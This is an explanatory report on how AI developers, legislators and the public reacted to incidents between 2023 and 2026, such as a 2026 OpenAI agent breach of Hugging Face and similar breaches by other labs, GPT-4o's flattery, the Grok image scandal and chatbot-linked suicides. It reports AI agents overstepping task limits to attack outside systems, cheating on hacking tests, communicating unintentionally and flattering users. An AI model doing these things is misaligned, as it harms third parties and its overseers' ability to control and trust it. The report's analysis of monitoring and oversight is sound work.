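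The reason for the two-week training pause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But if the pause was over when OpenAI disclosed it on August 18, it must have begun by August 4, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. On September 1, OpenAI said the pause came after the breach and was a chance to strengthen its training systems. The breach therefore probably prompted the pause, although early test results could have contributed.

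The breach may have strengthened even the response to the tests. In Fortune, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) linked the limits on Astra's release to OpenAI's caution after the Hugging Face breach. A rule written in 2025 can require safeguards, but people must still decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and how much protection is enough. They may judge both more strictly just after their company has accidentally broken into another company's computers.

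### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood had unusual access to OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days there over three visits and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. They confirmed that the attack was large, with about 700 agents taking part. OpenAI did not pay for the work but gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the models did, mostly between July 7 and 13. It does not assess OpenAI's remedies or confirm the claims in the company's own report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review except its general scope and terms. The researchers say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also say that when editing the review, they considered the risk of discouraging other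 companies from inviting outside investigators.

OpenAI's own statements are therefore the main evidence that it isolated its test systems and monitors them as promised. There is more public evidence about how the models behave. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation, with tempting but forbidden ways to cheat. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

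This result is encouraging, but the test was modelled on the last failure, and a company can train a model not to repeat a known mistake without fixing related ones. In late September, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back Astra's successor because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The problem remained, but OpenAI was still willing to delay a product over it two months after the breach.

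The pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, two days after publishing its report, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported Astra's release about a month after OpenAI paused work on it. OpenAI says it resumed the run only after putting new security requirements in place, so the quick restart doesn't necessarily mean that concern had faded.

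The better test will be whether OpenAI keeps paying for the protection. Isolated test environments need maintenance, but most of their cost comes at the start. Monitoring, like social distancing, remains a burden for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so monitoring $100 million of work would cost roughly another $20 million. If no further breach occurs, staff who need computing power for other research will have a reason to ask whether so much monitoring is still necessary. Only five months have passed since the breach, which is too soon to tell whether OpenAI will keep it up.

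### How the response spread to other developers

When OpenAI admitted responsibility in July, no comparable breach by Anthropic's models was publicly known. OpenAI's failure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, and on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this after OpenAI's disclosure. By September 9 Anthropic had reported a fourth incident, which dated from January, so the danger had existed for months before the search.

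Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had hacked a third party's system. An outside testing company had mistakenly given the model internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI reported further incidents involving its models at two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular. At Irregular, a configuration error had connected supposedly isolated tests to the public internet.

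These disclosures probably came close together because companies were looking harder for incidents and because OpenAI's disclosure had made it easier for others to admit their own. The first company to disclose an incident may look uniquely careless, but the fourth can describe its failure as an industry problem.

Anthropic announced its most sweeping known response on October 9. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including the false tip in Philadelphia, and said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The measure was large compared with the harm, which Anthropic considered minimal. A developer that treats incidents as evidence of underlying risk should respond this way. But the suspension also followed months of bad publicity, and European regulators were asking about such tests the same month. Outsiders can't tell how much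 each of these influenced the decision.

It is hard to tell whether developers with no public incident also changed, because by September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported at least one, leaving few leading American developers for comparison. The best example is Anthropic, which investigated during the nine days after OpenAI's admission, before any breach of its own was public.

The evidence that the whole industry reacted is weaker. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the frontier AI companies had signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", but signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than delaying a product. In the same article, Anthropic says its existing safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The breach led other companies to search for incidents, but there is much less evidence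 that it made them willing to stop training.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon shared examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Enough time has passed since then to check whether the company's promises lasted.

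OpenAI also had a warning before this release, as some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the model and later called that decision a mistake.

In a follow-up the next month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions and let some users try new versions early. The withdrawal was a direct reaction to public complaints, and it was easy because the company could restore the previous version.

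OpenAI kept at least part of its promise. Its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 gave the main model a flattery score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). The evidence from a year later is less clear, because the contents list of OpenAI's next such report in this comparison, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has no heading for flattery in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. It does have headings for obeying restrictions, not cheating on difficult hacking tasks, and unintended communication between agents, all of which were problems in the Hugging Face breach.

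This is weak evidence that OpenAI's most prominent tests follow its most recent embarrassment. The evidence is weak because a test can appear under another heading. For example, Astra's report includes simulated conversations about mental health, where excessive agreement would be a serious fault. Chatbot companies also made further changes after users died, partly under legal pressure, so they were still concerned about flattery. The promises about early trials and testers' impressions are harder to check because they concern decisions that OpenAI makes in private.

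### Precautions taken before any harm

Developers have also acted without waiting for an incident. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it applied stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These included filters to block help with making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Tests of earlier models had ruled out the need for these safeguards. Tests of Claude Opus 4 could not, so Anthropic applied them without having established that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

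The companies had also written the trigger in advance. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and in June 2025 it described how it was strengthening safeguards as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. In both cases, test results prompted the measure, and a policy already specified roughly what the company should do. In this respect the policies resemble the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

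Restricted access is another precaution of this kind. In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could find flaws in important software. Those organisations would use it to find and repair such flaws. Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It offers the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards for hacking and biology, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

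Anthropic began limiting access before the wave of disclosures, so it can't have been copying OpenAI's response to the breach. Its decision is strong evidence that capability alone can lead a company to restrict a product and give up some sales. The restrictions can also bring commercial benefits, such as close relationships with large customers and publicity about how powerful the model is. But a developer that cared only about incidents would have had no reason to impose them in April.

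Anticipatory measures can also miss dangers, because they cover only those someone thought to measure. OpenAI had thresholds for a model's hacking ability, but the Hugging Face breach began during a test of that ability, in which the models had weaker safeguards than the versions customers used. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and controls from ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. The company had concentrated these protections on released products and overlooked much of the danger in its own laboratory.

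### Commitments loosened as models improved

Some safeguards became weaker while models became more capable. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its risk framework to let it adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that any such change must not increase the overall level of risk, and mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The revision also tightened some rules by requiring new reports on how well safeguards worked.

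On May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it revised the security standard that came with them. The standard no longer required protecting the model against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal it. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had met its standard, although that standard was weaker than it had been two weeks earlier.

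Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training, a step similar to the one Anthropic had previously promised.

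Neither incidents nor falling risk can explain these decisions. Models were gaining dangerous abilities throughout the period, so a company that followed risk alone would have had reason to tighten its rules. The changes came in fairly quiet times, before the public knew that models had broken into real companies' systems, which fits the idea that caution fades when nothing goes wrong. But OpenAI's new clause and Anthropic's argument both concern what competitors might do. Competition can lead a company to weaken its precautions even when it correctly understands the danger. An incident may counteract that pressure for a while by making every developer more cautious at once.

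The breach may also have had a quite different effect, leading OpenAI to disband the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in late July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this.

In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries needed ways to coordinate the pace of development. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Each limit would rise only after developers showed that their safeguards were adequate. If every leading developer accepted the limits, none would fall behind the others by pausing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter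 than people AI can get*, Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

The proposal concerns future abilities, but it came four months after the breach, so it was probably a response to both expected risks and the incident. So far it is only a proposal. On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate and published the company's perplexity figures, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also warned that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. OpenAI's own investigation gives reason to take that warning seriously. The company found that it had sometimes rewarded models during reinforcement learning for breaking out of the limits of their tasks, and that this behaviour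 had become more common as training went on.

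## How lawmakers and regulators have responded to incidents

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, to ban "nudification" apps, which make realistic naked or sexual images of people without their consent. Such images had recently caused a scandal. The same amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies another 12 to 16 months to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and policing. The harms those requirements address had attracted much less recent attention.

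### How the EU came to ban nudification apps

The ban was not in the original amendment, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on November 19, 2025, to make the AI Act cheaper and simpler to follow. The list of measures in the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) includes nothing about sexual images.

About a month later, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social media platform X. Within days, people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on January 5 and 6. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. xAI restricted the feature, but AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) traces the EU ban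 to this scandal.

On January 26, the Commission began to investigate X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission could punish the platform under that law, but it confirmed in March that no EU law banned the tool itself. France and Spain were already pressing for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole amendment unless it included one. National governments added the ban to their negotiating position on March 10. Centre-right and centre-left members of the European Parliament agreed to it the next day.

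Nudification was an old problem by then. An app called DeepNude offered it in 2019, and in September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that local boys had made fake naked pictures of them. The Commission knew about such apps when it drafted the amendment but left them out. Grok did increase the danger by putting the tool in front of X's hundreds of millions of users, so the response was partly to a real change in risk. But the harm had been growing for years, and the ban came only after a scandal on a famous platform.

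The EU adopted the ban about six months after the scandal, and the ban has applied since December 2, 2026. That was fast for the EU, whose AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. The EU could act quickly because it already had a suitable bill in progress. The Oil Pollution Act passed quickly after the *Exxon Valdez* spill for a similar reason.

The ban is also broader than the scandal that prompted it. It covers systems built to make such images, and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, unless its provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Providers must also correct reported misuse. These duties will continue after public attention to Grok fades, if they are enforced. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria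 and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the date has moved to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The regulation's statement of reasons cites no evidence that high-risk systems have become safer or that experts had overestimated the danger.

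The Commission did not formally look for such evidence. It prepared no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature". *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, notes that EU guidelines normally require an assessment for proposals with a major impact, and that some stakeholders disputed the Commission's reasoning. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but gave no estimate of the harm that the rules would have prevented in the meantime.

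There is a reasonable case for the delay, because a company that does not know what a rule requires may spend a lot on paperwork and protect nobody, and a rule without a supervisor is easy to ignore. These arguments concern the EU's readiness, but the delay does not reduce the risk to people who apply for jobs through a biased hiring system in 2027. According to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, the EU's data protection authorities acknowledged the practical difficulties but warned that postponement could affect fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly.

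Fading attention does not explain the delay well. The Commission proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, as part of a wider campaign to make European companies more competitive, and Parliament approved it while AI was constantly in the news. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, told entrepreneurs, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", as quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Business groups had asked for more time, while consumer and civil rights groups had opposed the delay.

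The scandal may still have influenced which rules survived. A nudification ban costs most companies very little, and anyone who opposed it would have had to explain the decision to the victims. The high-risk rules impose costs on thousands of companies, and most of the people they protect do not know it, since someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may never find out. Parliament did resist some of the loosening. It obtained fixed dates for the high-risk rules, whereas the Commission had wanted the timing to depend on when standards were ready, and the final law cut a grace period for labelling AI-generated content from six months to four.

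### The deaths of young chatbot users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters. His death had little public effect until his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on October 22. Character.AI announced new protections for users under 18 the same day.

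The case of Adam Raine drew even more attention. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, about five weeks later. It also began developing software to estimate users' ages, so that teenagers would get a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

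Character.AI took its largest step on October 29, when it announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by November 25. The announcement came 20 months after Setzer's death but one day after two US senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The company was also facing several lawsuits. It may have been responding to the deaths, the legal risk or both. In the announcement, the company cited questions from regulators and concerns about teenagers.

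New York and California then passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law in May 2025 that requires the chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. It took effect that November. In California, State Senator Steve Padilla introduced a similar bill, SB 243, in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

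SB 243 requires companies to publish their procedures for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Families can sue over violations. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, which will give researchers a count that does not depend on lawsuits or news reports.

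The idea for the law dates from the months after Garcia's lawsuit, and the bill was already seven months old when Raine's parents sued. Their case probably helped it pass, and Newsom signed it 48 days after they sued.

The timing also shows that lawmakers reacted to publicity more than to the deaths themselves. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had used Character.AI, died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her family did not sue until September 2025, so her death could not have influenced the bills that legislators introduced in January 2025. Even earlier, in March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change, but no law followed directly from that case.

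Legislators had little evidence beyond the incidents themselves. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI published its first estimate of how often users discuss suicide. About 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped, but it does show that the problem extended far beyond the few people whose cases led to lawsuits. In this case, responding to incidents led lawmakers towards a common risk that nobody outside the companies could measure.

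Lawmakers did not always adopt strict rules, even when incidents drew intense attention. In the summer of 2025, while supporters of SB 243 were citing the deaths, legislators removed the bill's provision against designs that reward users unpredictably to keep them talking. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it could amount to a complete ban on companion chatbots for minors.

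### Cruise's driverless permits

Regulators can act much faster than legislatures when companies already need their permits to operate. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

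California was already becoming more cautious about Cruise before the pedestrian was hurt. In August 2023 another state agency allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to run paid taxis across San Francisco at all hours, despite city officials' complaints that the cars got in the way of firefighters. But a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet.

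The DMV suspended the permits partly because of the crash and partly because of what Cruise had told it. Officials said the company had shown them video of the collision but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

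One crash is weak evidence of how often a company's cars injure people. But a regulator that relies on a company's own reports has good reason to worry when it suspects that one of them is incomplete, because the others may be too. Officials seem to have treated the crash as evidence about Cruise in particular. The DMV did not restrict Waymo's permits, and in March 2024 the state let Waymo expand to Los Angeles. If officials had simply been frightened of driverless cars, they would probably have restricted both companies.

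Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis that December.

California stopped one company 22 days after the crash, but its general rules changed more slowly. In September 2024, Newsom signed a law that closed an obvious gap in the traffic code by letting police send a company a formal notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. The law took effect in July 2026, 33 months after the crash.

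### Europe's questions about the 2026 break-ins

The European Commission already had legal powers over AI developers when it began asking about the models that had broken into real companies' systems. On August 2, 2026, its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, gained the power to demand information and impose fines. This was 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

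Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, revealed the first formal requests for information on October 9. They cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

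On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of annual sales.

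It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over internal tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's drafters, like OpenAI before the breach, focused on models that companies put on the market.

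The break-ins clearly influenced the Commission's questions about containment, but they may have had less influence on its decision to start asking questions. The first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Because the AI Office's powers were new, it might have sent similar requests that autumn even if nothing had gone wrong. Politicians had also begun to worry before the summer. When they learned what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, someone asked Virkkunen whether the EU had enough experts to enforce its rules. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

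### Laws against harms that had not occurred

No disaster prompted the rules that the AI Office enforces. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to how people used it, and contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National governments worked to fill this gap during 2022. On December 6, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they adopted a position that covered general-purpose AI, so they must have drafted the position before the release.

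ChatGPT then made the subject much more urgent. The European Parliament added more detailed requirements to its position in June 2023, and the final law has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release was sudden and famous, and it affected lawmakers much as an accident might have. It was not an AI incident, however, since it did not have to hurt anyone to get attention.

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares it with Chinese and American rules. Companies that follow the code must prepare for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They must also define risk levels by what a model can do. At least one level must be one that no current model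 has reached, a requirement that is hard to explain as a reaction to past events.

California passed its law on the second attempt. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and argued that governments had waited too long to deal with the harms of earlier technologies. Newsom vetoed it that September. In the veto message he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill applied only to the largest models and could give people a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice.

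The experts' final report, in June 2025, noted that models had become much more capable since the veto and that there was more evidence they could contribute to biological and other weapons. The report relied partly on the developers' own tests. Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to include many of the experts' recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The bill's findings warn of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but cite no catastrophe that had already occurred. SB 53 is the clearest American example of a law that followed forecasts and capability tests. It is weaker than SB 1047, since it mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents.

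New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags. Hochul presented the law as building on California's and as a response to the federal government's failure to act. Another state's example can thus help a law pass even without a new incident or forecast.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The Hugging Face breach happened the same month, but legislators had almost certainly approved the bill before the breach, because they normally finish their main session by the end of May.

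China's measures have mixed origins. Regulators published a draft of the country's first broad rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final rules took effect in August 2023. The rules require providers of services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a subject for monitoring and prevention. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

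Zhang and colleagues interpret the plan as a sign that Chinese authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. They also find that existing Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe during development remain underdeveloped. No AI disaster prompted the plan, but it belongs to a system that China built after the 2003 SARS epidemic, when it created standard procedures for many kinds of emergencies. China could therefore use a system created in response to a past disaster to prepare for one that had not yet happened.

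### What companies must report

These laws will also affect which incidents governments hear about. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. In China, guidelines for generative AI divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and separate cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident.

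Laws written in advance can miss the incidents that happen. Several of the events that companies must report under SB 53 involve death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach. Whether OpenAI had to report it would probably depend on the law's provision about models that deceive their developers. In Europe, the difficulty is the exemption for research. Legislators expected that AI models might hack other organisations, but not that several companies' models would do it by accident during safety tests.

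### How long binding rules took

The table shows the time between each event becoming public and a measure taking effect. Where there was no incident, the time runs from ChatGPT's release.

| Event | Binding measure | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's California permits | 22 days |
| Grok images, around January 1, 2026 | EU ban on nudification systems | 11 months |
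| First lawsuit over Setzer's death, October 2024 | New York's companion chatbot law | 12 months |
| The same lawsuit | California's SB 243 | 14 months |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | China's rules on generative AI | 8 months |
| The same release | EU rules for general-purpose models | 32 months |
| The same release | California's SB 53 | 37 months |
| The same release | New York's RAISE Act | 49 months |

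Outside China, laws that followed visible harm took 11 to 14 months, while laws against expected harm took two and a half to four years. This is partly because it is easier to agree that a chatbot should respond to a suicidal child than to decide how a company should prove that its model can't help someone build a weapon. The difference also depends on the starting date. SB 53 took just over six months if counted from the experts' report instead of ChatGPT's release.

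The table includes only events that led to a rule. DeepNude and the case in Belgium would have much longer times or none, so the table can't show how quickly governments usually respond to an incident. It does show that speed depends on whether regulators already have relevant powers or lawmakers already have a relevant law in progress. The DMV had a permit to suspend, and the EU had an amendment under negotiation. The Hugging Face breach has not yet produced a new binding rule in Europe, but the AI Office could demand answers within 80 days because lawmakers had given it that power before the breach.

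### Whether rules loosened as attention faded

Governments have relaxed several AI rules, usually for reasons other than fading attention. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, because he and his party considered it a burden on innovation. Lower risk can't explain the decision, since tests at the time showed models becoming more capable. The change of government explains it better than fading attention does.

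In June 2025, the federal road safety regulator decided to require fewer crash reports. This is closer to the pattern of fading caution, because the decision came 20 months after the Cruise crash, with no comparable scandal in between. But officials presented the change as part of a race with China, and good safety data from Waymo gave them some reason to think the average driverless car had become less dangerous.

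New York weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the maximum is now $1 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and public interest in AI was not obviously falling that year.

Nobody has repealed the rules that followed visible harm, but SB 243 is less than a year old and the nudification ban has applied for only a few days. Visible victims may also protect a law from its opponents. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge some state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law that would override others. As Zhang and colleagues note, an executive order generally cannot override these state laws without an act of Congress. The order called for the federal proposal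 to leave state child safety laws alone, but made no such exception for laws against catastrophic risks.

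## Public concern and safety funding after AI incidents

Americans became much more worried about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, and overall they have stayed about as worried since. Concern rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT and well-known researchers warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, not because of any accident. The break-ins of July 2026 were real AI incidents, but the best-timed polls show little change in concern after them.

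Pollsters can measure changes in public concern only by repeating the same question, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. But many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, and only 9% gave a positive answer in the surveys by Pew and Gallup. A difference between one pollster's spring figure and another's autumn figure may therefore reflect different wording rather than a change in opinion.

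### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

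Pew surveyed about 11,000 adults in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release on November 30, so the release alone had hardly affected concern by then. The next survey, of similar size, began on July 31, 2023. Between the surveys, ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the surveys were more than seven months apart, we can't tell how much of the rise in concern came from these warnings and how much from people's own experience of ChatGPT.

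The total has been steady since 2023, but there have been large changes within age groups. The table shows the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Among people aged 50 to 64, concern about AI rose 16 points in 2023 and then fell 12, much as flood insurance coverage rises after a flood and then declines. Among adults under 30, it rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Jobs may be part of the reason, since the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years. These changes are too large and steady to be only chance, although figures for a single age group can be off by several points.

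Concern faded more on other survey questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup ran the earlier rounds in the spring. If it did so again in 2026, concern had returned to about its 2023 level before the July break-ins.

Fear of extinction also declined for a time. On April 3, 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter appeared, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That November, 43% of 1,989 adults gave those answers. According to MarketingProfs, the figure was down to 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024. Chance could explain much of the first drop, but not the whole ten-point decline. Question order may also account for part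 of the decline, because YouGov asked the April question after two others, which could have affected the answers.

Fear of extinction faded within 20 months, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict, but the general unease that Pew measures did not. This may be because warnings about extinction dropped out of the news while people kept encountering AI at work and on their phones. However, YouGov (2025) found that fear of extinction began to rise again after March 2025, more than a year before the break-ins.

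How much people hear about AI is also a poor guide to how much they worry about it. In other Pew surveys, the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in late 2022 to 33% in summer 2023 and 47% in June 2025. Overall worry did not rise between the last two surveys. People may have grown used to hearing about AI, although many had also started using it and found it useful.

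News counts and search data have a similar weakness. In 2009, newspaper coverage of swine flu collapsed within a month, so the loss of interest was easy to see. But newspapers now write about AI every day because of share prices, new products and data centres, so the number of articles can stay high after interest in an incident has faded. Google Trends shows searches relative to the busiest moment in the chosen period, not the number of searches, and many people who search for "AI" just want a chatbot. A researcher would have to separate articles and searches about AI's dangers from all the others before using either source for a before-and-after comparison for July 2026.

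### Polls before and after the break-ins

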